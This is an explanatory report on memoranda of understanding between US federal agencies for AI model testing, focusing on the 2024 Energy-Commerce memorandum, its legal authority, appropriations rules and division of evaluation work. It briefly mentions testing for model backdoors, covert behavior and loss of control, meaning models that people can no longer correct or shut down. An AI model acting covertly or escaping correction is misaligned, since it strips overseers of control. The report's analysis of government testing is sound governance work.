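# Memoranda of understanding between US federal agencies as a tool for AI safety governance

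## What a memorandum between agencies is, and who tests AI for the US government

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of what two or more parties intend to do together. US federal agencies sign MOUs with one another to share data, lend staff or divide up work. An MOU usually transfers no money and creates no legally enforceable duties. Since 2024, federal agencies have signed at least three that deal with artificial intelligence, mostly because no single agency has everything needed for a serious test of an advanced AI model. The office with the measurement expertise leads only unclassified tests, and the department that holds the nuclear secrets and the supercomputers is not the AI companies' main point of contact.

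Such a test is usually called an evaluation, a structured trial of what a model can do and what harm it could help someone cause. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Experts chose its 600 chemistry questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, because the answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable at the time) on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which relies on the company's own figures, models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as open to misuse.

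Scale's government partner was a small testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The office has changed its name twice since 2023, so this report calls it "the center".

### Agreements that look like an MOU

The partnership behind DualChem is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a binding agreement for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The government may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the partner, and the parties agree in advance who will own any invention. Scale and the center announced their CRADA in February 2025, and the first benchmark came about twenty months later. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. NIST also lists a CRADA between the center and the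 nonprofit OpenMined.

A testing agreement between the center and a company is looser than a memorandum between agencies. The AI developer gives the center access to a model voluntarily and can stop doing so. NIST has called some of these agreements "memoranda of understanding," so they can be confused with the agency kind. The two are drafted very differently, because a company has trade secrets and a commercial release date to protect.

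The center also has an MOU with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, on sharing research and model testing, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026. No one has authority over both signatories, although the document looks much like an MOU between two US agencies. If the Departments of Energy and Commerce disagree over a memorandum, the White House can order them to carry it out, but it has no such authority over the British government.

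Unlike an MOU, an interagency agreement commits one federal agency to pay another for goods or services, often under the authority of the Economy Act of 1932. If the center wanted to buy a month of supercomputer time from a national laboratory, an MOU could record that both sides are interested, but the purchase would need a funded agreement.

A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of agreement it is. It is more useful to check the signature page first and then look for a payment clause.

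### Statutes, rules and executive orders

No MOU can compel an agency that never wanted to take part. For that the government needs something stronger.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. Congress can use a statute to create an office, give it duties and authorize money for it, and the law stands until a later Congress changes it. For example, Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 over a veto on 1 January 2021, as one division of a larger defense act. According to CounselStack's copy of the US Code, that act is the source of section 278h-1 of title 15, one of NIST's legal authorities for work on AI. The center has no statute of its own. In January 2026 MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a bill to codify the center, which means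 giving an office that the executive branch created a basis in law.

An agency writes a rule, or regulation, under a power granted by statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Unlike an agreement between agencies, a rule can bind companies and private individuals. NIST has no general power to make rules about AI, and its standards and guidelines for the industry are voluntary.

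Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. The order cites the legal authority the president relies on, and it binds those officials but does not directly bind companies. In June 2026, for example, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section, on the secure deployment of frontier models, assigned tasks to the secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security, with a deadline of sixty days. Agencies negotiating an MOU, by contrast, have to agree on their own deadlines, and outsiders may not notice when they miss one. But an order lasts only as long as a president wants it to. Trump revoked his predecessor's directives on AI within a week of returning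 to office in January 2025.

### Who holds what

NIST's strength is measurement, and the center applies it to AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* first describes the center as the industry's main contact in government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behavior, and it is to work out evaluation methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. This description nearly matches the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025 for the previous version of the office, but it uses "SI" in place of "AI" throughout.

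The word "unclassified" in that list matters most for memoranda, because the center needs partners for any test that involves classified information. Federal officials and AI firms also have no legal obligation to act on the center's findings, according to Transformer. In 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from Anthropic. The center seems to have run its own tests only days before the shutdown, but Transformer describes its part in the decision as peripheral.

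The Department of Energy (DOE) has much of what the center lacks. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. DOE's seventeen national laboratories, most of them run by contractors, employ weapons scientists and operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers. To judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is accurate enough to be dangerous, an examiner has to know the right answer, and only people with a security clearance may know it. The same holds for parts of chemistry and biology, and the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists classified evaluations in both fields among the two departments' joint aims. DOE also has testbeds, which are controlled computing environments where researchers can try out AI systems.

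DOE's computing power has become more politically important since November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of joining the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system. Transformer mentions a supercomputing agreement between DOE and AI companies, and reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the department. Still, the executive branch has made the center, not DOE, the industry's main point of contact with the government.

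The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government. It also runs USAi, a secure platform on which agencies can try out and adopt generative AI systems. Unlike a standards agency or a weapons laboratory, GSA has civil servants using the models for everyday work and a say in which products the government buys. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement in which CAISI agrees to help GSA and its partner agencies develop methods for judging the performance and security of AI systems in real workflows.

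NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* is the handiest guide to the defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. It announces the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes to work on AI and national security, and names the founding members as of November 2024. The Pentagon's members were the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Homeland Security's was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending civilian networks, power grids and similar infrastructure. The National Institutes of Health joined for biomedicine, and DOE joined with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce drew on more than ten agencies.

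These bodies can offer knowledge of real attacks and adversaries, much of which can never appear in a public report. Some of them are also heavy users of AI. The Pentagon's AI office, which took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, supports the Maven Smart System and a department-wide data platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The June order gave NSA and CISA their own tasks on frontier models, so they no longer need the center's invitation to work on them.

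### The center's three names and its budget

The Biden administration set up the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), under the president's executive order on AI (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the office's main role largely unchanged. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's old topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited the next day. The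 order led to the office's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was in use by 12 October (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the order, the new vocabulary applies to official communications, websites and non-statutory documents, and existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. A new MOU would presumably count as a non-statutory document, so its drafters would use "SI". Older memoranda use the center's name at the time, so a search for one name will miss some of them.

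The center is small. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Four months earlier, Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios differ mostly because Transformer counted borrowed money. It added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading agencies' technology, to the same $10 million from Congress, for a total of about $15 million for the year. Both ratios imply a British budget of somewhere between $80 million and $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the center can plan on, because the loan runs out.

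In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded a single task order worth $821 million for integration work on its data platform, enough to cover the center's regular allocation for more than eighty years. The center's small budget limits what a memorandum can do for it. An MOU normally brings no money, so the center gets from its partners only what they can spare from their own budgets, and it has little to offer in return except its methods and its contact with the companies.

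### AI memoranda by date

Federal agencies have announced at least these memoranda with one another on AI:

- **August 2024:** DOE and the Department of Commerce, through NIST, on research, testing and evaluation for AI safety; the departments made it public on 30 October.
- **March 2026:** The center and GSA, on evaluating the AI systems that agencies use and buy through USAi; NIST announced it on 18 March.
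- **August 2026:** NIST and DOE's Office of Science, on using AI for research under the Genesis Mission; NIST announced it on 4 August.

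## Legal authority, money and binding force

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, signed in the summer of 2024, is six pages long but has only one sentence on each side's authority, two short paragraphs on money and one sentence on binding force. A drafter could easily copy these provisions into a new agreement, but whether that is safe depends on statutes that mostly have nothing to do with AI, and an official can lose their job over a mistake about money.

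### Whether each agency already has the power

Federal agencies have the powers that Congress gives them, plus any that the president can delegate from his own. Signing an MOU does not add to those powers. For example, if neither agency can lawfully test a model for chemical weapons risk, an MOU between them does not make such testing lawful. An MOU therefore normally names the statutes that each party relies on, and the drafter should be able to match every planned task to one of them.

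DOE relied on a single provision, section 646 of its founding act, now 42 U.S.C. 7256. It allows the Secretary of Energy to make and pay for contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other similar transactions" with public agencies and private parties where he thinks it necessary for the department's functions. The provision does not list those functions, so DOE's authority to judge whether a model contains too much information about warheads has to come from its other statutes, on research and nuclear security. The authority clause cites none of them. The omission is probably harmless, since nuclear weapons are clearly DOE's business. For a less obvious task, such as testing whether a model could escape human control, a drafter should cite a statute that authorizes the work as well as one that authorizes the agreement. For any agreement under section 7256, the Secretary may contract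 and pay only to the extent that Congress has already appropriated the money.

Commerce cited four sections of title 15. The broadest, section 272(b), authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter." It lists thirteen functions, which include entering into contracts and research agreements, developing methods for testing equipment and systems (including those the government uses), working with other agencies on standard practices, and advising the government on technical problems. These actions must serve the chapter's purposes, which Congress rewrote in 1988, mainly with manufacturing in mind. Section 271 refers to measurement, quality assurance, product reliability and public safety, and the last of these is the most natural basis for tests of dangerous capabilities.

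Section 272(c) lists 32 activities that NIST may undertake in carrying out those functions. They include research on standards and test methods for using computers effectively and protecting the information in them. Another item covers testbeds for privacy-enhancing technologies, which the 2024 memorandum also addresses. The last item permits "other activities similar" to the rest, as the director sees fit. Section 273, the U.S. Code's *Functions; for whom exercised* (2024), lets NIST work for the federal government, friendly foreign governments, states, universities and companies, among others. NIST may therefore perform its existing functions for DOE, but the section does not give it new ones.

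The closest fit is section 278h-1, on AI standards. It requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It also allows NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including how well they withstand attacks, and on ways of auditing them. A 2022 amendment lets the director set up testbeds "in coordination with other Federal agencies," including testbeds for finding the conditions under which an AI system fails. That covers a good deal of what the center does with DOE. Testing a company's finished model goes beyond developing test methods, and the legal case for it rests partly on the general language of section 272. That case is reasonable as long as the company takes part voluntarily, but none of the four sections lets NIST require anyone to provide a model.

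The 2024 memorandum's background section describes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which told NIST to work with DOE on testing environments. Its authority clause, however, cites only statutes. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the memorandum therefore lost one of its stated reasons but kept its legal basis. A new memorandum could also cite 42 U.S.C. 18937, which the 2024 text omits. In that section, Congress directs NIST to keep supporting the development of AI and to carry out the activities of the 2020 AI act.

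An authority can come with restrictions. Under section 272, NIST helps industry write voluntary guidance on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Federal, state and local agencies may not regulate anyone using information that companies give NIST for that work. If the center planned to pass company information to a partner with regulatory powers, its lawyers would need to know which paragraph NIST had collected it under.

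### Whether money can move

An appropriation is a law that gives an agency money for stated purposes, usually for a limited time. An authorization of appropriations only sets how much Congress may appropriate later. Section 278h-1 authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025 and lists no amount for later years. That figure was a ceiling for all of that work, and it gave the center no money.

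Four rules then decide what an agency may do with the money it does get.

- **Purpose.** An agency may spend an appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. DOE cannot use nuclear security money to help Commerce study hiring software, even if both departments think the study worthwhile.
- **Augmentation.** An agency may not top up its own appropriation from outside sources unless a statute allows it. If Congress gives the center $10 million and another department adds $2 million worth of free labor, the center is running a $12 million program that Congress never approved.
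- **The Antideficiency Act.** Officials may not commit or spend more than they have, or commit money before Congress appropriates it. Chapter 15 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (2012) has separate sections on disciplinary action and on a criminal penalty.
- **Transfers.** Under the U.S. Code's *Withdrawal and credit* section, 31 U.S.C. 1532, an agency may move money from one appropriation account to another only when a law authorizes it. The money normally keeps its original purpose and limits after the move.

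An MOU is not a law, so it cannot authorize a transfer, but an agency can commit money by accident when it signs one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, publishes the standard manual on these questions, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006). It describes an obligation as "a definite commitment which creates a legal liability of the Government" to pay for goods or services. GAO deliberately keeps this definition general and examines each transaction individually, so calling an agreement a "memorandum of understanding" does not prevent it from creating an obligation. If the center signed a promise to pay a laboratory $100,000 for computer time, it might well have obligated $100,000, and it would need to have the money the day it signed.

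The 2024 memorandum avoids this by making all cooperation depend on available funding and staff, having each side pay its own costs, and not providing for any exchange of "funds, reimbursement, or manpower." Manpower is easy to overlook because lending a colleague for a few weeks does not seem like spending.

A loan of staff between federal agencies is usually called a detail. GAO defines it as a temporary assignment to a different position, after which the employee returns to regular duties. The leading decision is GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985), on staff of the Department of Health and Human Services. GAO found that an agency that lends staff without being repaid generally breaks the purpose rule, because it is using its own appropriation to support someone else's program. GAO also said it would stop following its earlier, more relaxed decisions where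 they conflicted with this one.

GAO allowed agencies to lend staff without repayment in some cases. An agency may do so for work similar or related to what it ordinarily does, since its own appropriation covers that work. It may also do so when the loan is brief, few people are involved, the cost is minimal and there is no practical alternative. GAO did not say how long "brief" is, but *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, from the Commerce Department's Office of the Assistant General Counsel for Administration, sets a limit of one year in total, approved in steps of no more than 120 days. Congress can also make exceptions by statute. For staff loans involving the State Department, GAO found laws that waive repayment on loans of up to a year, and on loans of up to two years for as many as fifteen people at a time.

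An agency can go unpaid even when an MOU provides for repayment. The Small Business Administration (SBA) borrowed an employee from the Office of Personnel Management from 31 May to 30 September 1994, under a signed memorandum that provided for repayment of salary and benefits. GAO's *Reimbursable Interagency Details* records that by 25 May 1999, more than four and a half years after the loan ended, the SBA had still not received a bill. GAO pointed out that a loan without repayment would, outside the limited exceptions, violate the purpose rule. A drafter could prevent an unintended violation by naming who sends the invoice and when it is due.

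If the agencies choose a paid agreement under the Economy Act, 31 U.S.C. 1535, the U.S. Code sets four conditions for the order:

1. The ordering agency has the money available.
2. Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
3. The agency filling the order can provide the goods or services itself or get them by contract.
4. The head of the agency decides that a commercial company could not provide them as conveniently or cheaply.

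AcqNotes' *Economy Act*, a reference page for procurement staff, adds that officials must put the reasons in writing, and that the act applies only where no more specific authority exists. The ordering agency may pay in advance or on delivery, and the two agencies later adjust any advance to match the actual cost. Any restriction on the ordering agency's money also applies to the order, so an agency can't use a partner to buy something it couldn't have bought itself.

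The order obligates the buyer's appropriation, but when that appropriation's period of availability ends, the buyer must release any money the other agency has not yet obligated by doing the work or placing a contract for it. An order placed late in the fiscal year, with money that expires on 30 September, can lose much of its funding before testing has properly started.

Under 15 U.S.C. 275a, the Secretary of Commerce must charge for services NIST performs under section 273 unless the Secretary determines that waiving the charge best serves the government. Section 275b also requires a charge for certain work that other agencies request under a statute naming NIST as their adviser or helper. No charge is required if Congress has specifically funded the work, and the Secretary may waive it if the cost to NIST is nominal. The 2024 memorandum cites section 273 as an authority but has each side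 bear its own costs. Joint research is arguably not a "service," so these two provisions can be consistent. But if the center evaluates a product free of charge for a partner's own use, Commerce should record its reason for not charging.

### One project, paid for in different ways

In an invented example, the center asks DOE for six laboratory scientists to help with a joint evaluation for eight weeks. That is 48 person-weeks, which cost $480,000 at $10,000 each. The center also asks for 50,000 processor-hours on a laboratory computer, which cost $100,000 at $2 each. The total is $580,000, or 5.8% of the center's regular $10 million budget, excluding the center's own staff costs.

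| Arrangement | Who pays the $580,000 | Left of the center's $10 million | What could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded MOU | DOE, from its existing appropriation | $10 million | The work is not DOE's own, or DOE needs the scientists elsewhere |
| Economy Act order | The center | $9.42 million | The order fails one of the four conditions, or the money expires |
| New appropriation to DOE | DOE, from the new money | $10 million | Congress does not act |
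| New appropriation to the center | The center, from the new money, through an Economy Act order | $10 million | Congress does not act, or the order fails a condition |

The unfunded MOU is lawful only if DOE's scientists are doing DOE's own work, not giving the center free help. If the project tests whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear device, DOE has its own reasons to want the answer, so its appropriation can cover the scientists. If the project instead tests how well a model writes ordinary software, for a report that only Commerce needs, DOE is paying for Commerce's program. The exception for small loans of staff would be hard to use, because although eight weeks is well inside the Commerce lawyers' limit of 120 days, six people and $480,000 are not obviously minimal.

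The six scientists probably work for a laboratory's contractor, so they are not federal employees on detail. The purpose rule still applies, because DOE pays the contractor from its appropriations. Under the 2024 memorandum, laboratory staff take part at DOE's direction and in line with the laboratories' operating contracts. The six scientists should do DOE's part of a joint project, under a DOE task description, and not work as extra staff for the center.

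With an Economy Act order the center pays, and it can spend its money on a test that matters only to Commerce. Commercial cloud providers also sell processor-hours, so to meet the fourth condition an official would have to explain why a laboratory's machine is cheaper or more convenient. That is easy if the test needs a classified system and harder if it doesn't. If the scientists finish in seven weeks, the labor costs $420,000 and the center owes $520,000 in all. If the center's money expires halfway through, with four weeks of labor and half of the computing done, the center can still use it to pay the $290,000 owed for that work. Unless DOE has already committed the other $290,000 under its contract with the laboratory's operator, the center has to release it and pay for the remaining weeks out of next year's budget.

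The center can afford one such order, but one a month would cost almost $7 million a year, about 70% of its regular budget. It will therefore rely mostly on unfunded MOUs and tend to choose projects its partners already want to do.

A new appropriation removes that pressure, but it matters which agency receives it. If Congress gives DOE $580,000 for AI evaluations, DOE can pay its laboratories. If the money goes to the center instead, the center still has to buy the scientists' time from DOE and complete the Economy Act paperwork, unless Congress also authorizes a transfer.

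### When one side does not deliver

If DOE recalled its scientists from the project for more urgent work, Commerce could complain but would have no legal claim under the unfunded MOU. The U.S. Department of Energy memorandum "does not create any legally binding obligations between the Parties," and most of its wording is consistent with that. The parties "intend to" cooperate, meet and share information, which describes a plan they can change rather than a duty, as "shall" would. Even notice of withdrawal is not mandatory, since a party that wants to leave "should" give at least thirty days' notice.

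The wording is not entirely consistent. DOE "will make its best effort within existing processes" to meet requests for computer time, and laboratory staff "will participate" in the joint work. These promises are no more enforceable than the rest because of the sentence on binding force, but they invite misunderstanding. A program manager at the center could rely on the word "will" when planning a test, without having read the general provisions.

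Congress can require agencies to sign an MOU and specify what it must contain. In 2005 it enacted a provision that DOE and the SBA "shall enter into" a memorandum by 30 September of that year on how to measure DOE's contracting with small businesses, and it listed what the method had to include. Because these requirements were statutory, the two agencies could not have waived them by agreement.

Putting "shall" into an ordinary MOU between DOE and Commerce would do little to make it enforceable in court. Both departments are part of the same legal person, the United States, and federal courts decide disputes only between genuinely opposed parties. The Justice Department would also normally represent both of them. In *United States v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1949), the Supreme Court let the government sue one of its own agencies, but the government's real opponents were railroads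 from which it wanted money back. A dispute between DOE and Commerce over staff, for example, would involve no such outside party.

Agencies take disagreements to higher officials instead. Executive Order 12146, from 1979, tells agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to submit a legal dispute between them to the Attorney General before going to court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually writes the answer. That route suits a question such as whether DOE's appropriation can pay for a given test. A dispute over priorities, such as who gets the supercomputer in March, goes to the White House if the two secretaries cannot settle it. Few officials would take a $580,000 project to the White House, so in most cases the agency that wants to end the work stops participating.

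The 2024 memorandum names a coordinator in each department but sets out no steps for resolving a disagreement between them. A drafter could add some without extra funding, such as giving the coordinators ten working days to agree before the matter goes to the people who signed the memorandum. These steps would create no legal duty either, but they would make a request harder to ignore.

An AI company or advocacy group that wants a court to make the agencies carry out the evaluations they announced is in an even weaker position. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue over some failures to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. The case concerned a federal land-use plan that said what the Bureau of Land Management "will" do, and the court held that such statements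 do not normally bind the bureau. An MOU that mostly says what the agencies "intend to" do, subject to available funds, gives a plaintiff an even weaker basis for suing.

An outsider has a better chance of challenging an agency's later actions than the MOU itself. If GSA kept a product off a government contract because of a joint evaluation, the vendor could contest the decision, and the MOU would be at most evidence. A company that wants enforceable protection for its trade secrets needs a separate agreement. The 2024 memorandum leaves the coordinators and their lawyers to negotiate these agreements as needed.

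The sentence on binding force leaves a small gap because it rules out obligations "between the Parties" but does not cover anyone else. Presidents routinely end executive orders with a line stating that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the same line would fit in an MOU.

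## Dividing the testing work: the 2024 Energy-Commerce memorandum

Federal agencies have announced three AI memoranda with one another, and only the 2024 one between DOE and Commerce divides the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anyone drafting a similar agreement will probably start from its text. Nearly all the substance of its eleven clauses is in clause 5, which lists what each department intends to do.

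The parties are DOE, which here includes NNSA, and the Department of Commerce, represented by NIST. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed on 22 July 2024. Jill Hruby signed as head of NNSA, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, signed for Commerce on 22 August. The center is not a party, although its director became Commerce's coordinator. Having NIST as the signatory turned out to be convenient, because the center has since changed its name.

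### Who tests for what

Under the memorandum, the Department of Energy (DOE) leads both unclassified and classified evaluations for radiological and nuclear threats. DOE also "performs" both kinds of evaluation for chemical and biological threats, but the memorandum does not make it the lead. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations of a model's effects on national security, public safety, the economy and society. The examples given are chemical, biological, cyber, autonomy and loss-of-control threats. The memorandum does not define the last two, but autonomy usually means that a model can act for long stretches without a person directing it, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

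| Threat | Unclassified evaluations | Classified evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; DOE also performs them | DOE performs them; no named lead |
| Cyber | Commerce leads | No one named |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | No one named |

*Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, leaves the word "unclassified" out of its summary of the memorandum, giving the impression that Commerce leads all tests for chemical and biological threats.

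Both departments have a claim to the unclassified chemical and biological tests. The overlap probably goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, for example in biosecurity, and DOE to build its own tools for evaluating biological and chemical threats. The memorandum keeps both roles, with one department leading tests and the other performing them, but does not explain the difference.

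Suppose a company lends the government a new model for two weeks before release. The center wants to run an unclassified test of whether the model would help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium, and a DOE laboratory has a similar test. Commerce has the lead, so the center's test presumably goes first, and a sensible DOE manager would offer the laboratory's biologists to help. But if both tests go ahead and the results disagree, the memorandum has no rule for which one to report to the company. If the laboratory also has a classified version of the test, DOE can run it without asking Commerce, because Commerce has no role in classified tests.

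The nuclear assignment has a smaller flaw. Commerce's list is "not limited to" the threats it names, and a nuclear threat is a threat to national security, so the text, read literally, makes both departments the lead for unclassified nuclear tests. An October 2024 national security memorandum, a presidential directive to the agencies concerned, settled the point. It put Commerce in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, except for nuclear risk, which it reserved for DOE (White House, 2024).

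Classified cyber tests are a larger gap, because DOE's list of evaluations does not mention cyber and Commerce's role is limited to unclassified work. The drafters may have left these tests out because the NSA, the obvious agency to run them, was not a party. The October directive gave the NSA 120 days to develop the capability to run rapid classified tests of whether models could help with offensive cyber operations. It also gave DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the center 210 days to plan classified chemical and biological tests together, and gave DOE 270 days to set up a pilot project with the facilities to run them.

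For about nineteen months, a presidential directive covered much of what the two departments had left open. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo*. He addressed its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to the Secretary of Energy and fourteen other officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, so it is unlikely to give the center new duties.

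Three days earlier, the White House order on frontier models had required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must consult NIST, but the order does not list DOE among the agencies in charge. The agencies now responsible for classified cyber tests are therefore not signatories to the 2024 memorandum. The memorandum still has no lead agency for classified chemical and biological tests.

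Under the memorandum, DOE intends to brief Commerce staff on classified results "as necessary and appropriate," if those staff have the right clearances and a need to know. Both departments also intend to share techniques and results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The memorandum sets no deadline for either. The October directive required agencies to send their test results to the center within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules, but that requirement lapsed with the rest of the directive.

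### Access to models, laboratories and outside partners

Commerce leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. A company can deal with one office instead of two, and DOE does not have to build its own team of negotiators. The center had an early chance to play this role in the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

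DOE depends heavily on how well Commerce negotiates. If an agreement admitted only the center's own staff, DOE would have nothing to test, even though Commerce had done what it said it intended to do. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes new agreements with better terms for DOE. These agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow evaluators from across the government to take part and support testing in classified environments. DOE can also bypass Commerce, because clause 10 leaves each department free to work with any other organization. That freedom weakens Commerce's position as the sole negotiator, but DOE might not have signed without it.

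The memorandum covers access to a model but not what happens after a test. If DOE found that a model revealed too much about a nuclear device, someone would have to notify the developer. The memorandum does not assign that job, which the October directive had given to the center.

Commerce also intends to work with DOE's program offices when it deals with the national laboratories, so that DOE headquarters knows what its laboratories have agreed to do. It intends to put DOE in touch with foreign governments and independent evaluators as well. Laboratory staff who want to join the center's consortium of outside organizations need a separate agreement.

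The remaining tasks have less to do with dangerous capabilities. DOE plans to write versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, for fields where its laboratories have expertise. Both departments plan to work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyze data without exposing the individuals or companies it describes. Commerce's share of this work includes guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset.

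### "Intend," "will" and "agree"

Nearly all of clause 5 uses "intend to," but a few sentences in the memorandum are firmer. The promises on laboratory staff and computer time both use "will," though each sentence also limits the promise. DOE directs the staff, so it decides who works on what. Requests for computer time go through "existing processes," so the center presumably waits in the same queue as everyone else.

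The memorandum uses the verb "agree" only once, in a clause on publicity, where the parties agree that Commerce will describe DOE on its web pages as a partner of the center, and that DOE will do the same for the center, NIST and Commerce. This is the firmest language in the document, perhaps because adding a line to a website takes very few resources.

The memorandum's verbs don't reliably show what the departments have to do. Both departments "should" follow applicable laws, which they must do anyway. Commerce "intends to" write its guidelines on differential privacy, but when Locascio signed, the president had already ordered NIST to finish them by late October 2024. Under clause 10, none of the promises is legally binding or commits any funds. A "will" may still help in an argument between officials. If DOE turned down a request for computer time, the center's coordinator could ask what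 effort it had made, and DOE would need an answer.

The two press releases together would lead a reader to expect staff to move in both directions, but clause 10 of the memorandum makes no provision for any exchange of "manpower." The Department of Energy (DOE) announced that it and its laboratories could now lend their technical capacity and expertise to the center and NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding* is otherwise much the same, but it describes the center and NIST as lending theirs to DOE and its laboratories.

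### Terms for running the agreement

Each department has a principal coordinator who is responsible for answering requests from the other. The memorandum names Helena Fu, then director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, and Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the center. Either department can replace its coordinator by written notice, without amending the memorandum. By May 2026 the center had a different director, Chris Fall. Coordinators can also delegate tasks, but they must tell each other in writing what they have delegated and for how long.

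The departments expect the coordinators to meet at least once a year, and more often if necessary. The yearly minimum keeps the agreement from lapsing through neglect, but it is low given that developers release new models every few months. Five meetings would satisfy it for the memorandum's whole term. The departments can also talk through the TRAINS Taskforce, to which DOE belongs.

A department that wants to leave should give at least 30 days' notice, which gives the other time to finish a test, return data or find another laboratory. Thirty days may be too short for a large evaluation, so the departments could agree to complete any test that has already started.

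The memorandum took effect when both departments had signed it, and it expires after five years, on 22 August 2029. An expiry date gives the parties a reason to review whether the arrangement is still useful, since a memorandum without one can remain in effect long after everyone who understood it has left. The departments may renew the memorandum by written agreement, and they may extend it to other areas or end it early by mutual written consent.

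The departments intend to mark sensitive information before sharing it. Where a company's secrets or other sensitive material need protection, the coordinators and their lawyers negotiate a further agreement. Using a separate agreement means that the terms can fit the particular company and test, and that the memorandum itself can be public. But if the lawyers start only when a company offers its model, they may still be negotiating when the company releases it. A standard agreement written in advance would avoid most of this delay. Under Clause 11, each department keeps oversight of the security of its own technologies and programs, so Commerce staff who use a DOE system would have to follow DOE's rules.

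### What the text lacks

The memorandum has no work plan. It does not name a first model to test, set a date for a first joint evaluation or give a number of tests per year, so nobody can tell from the text whether the departments are behind schedule. The departments do not have to report to Congress or publish their results, and there is no procedure for settling disagreements between them. The list of joint tasks in clause 5 has just two entries and ends with a semicolon and the word "and," so a third entry may have been removed.

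Apart from the yearly meeting, the memorandum's only deadline for action is for joint press releases, which the departments intended to issue within 30 days of signing. They issued them after 69 days.

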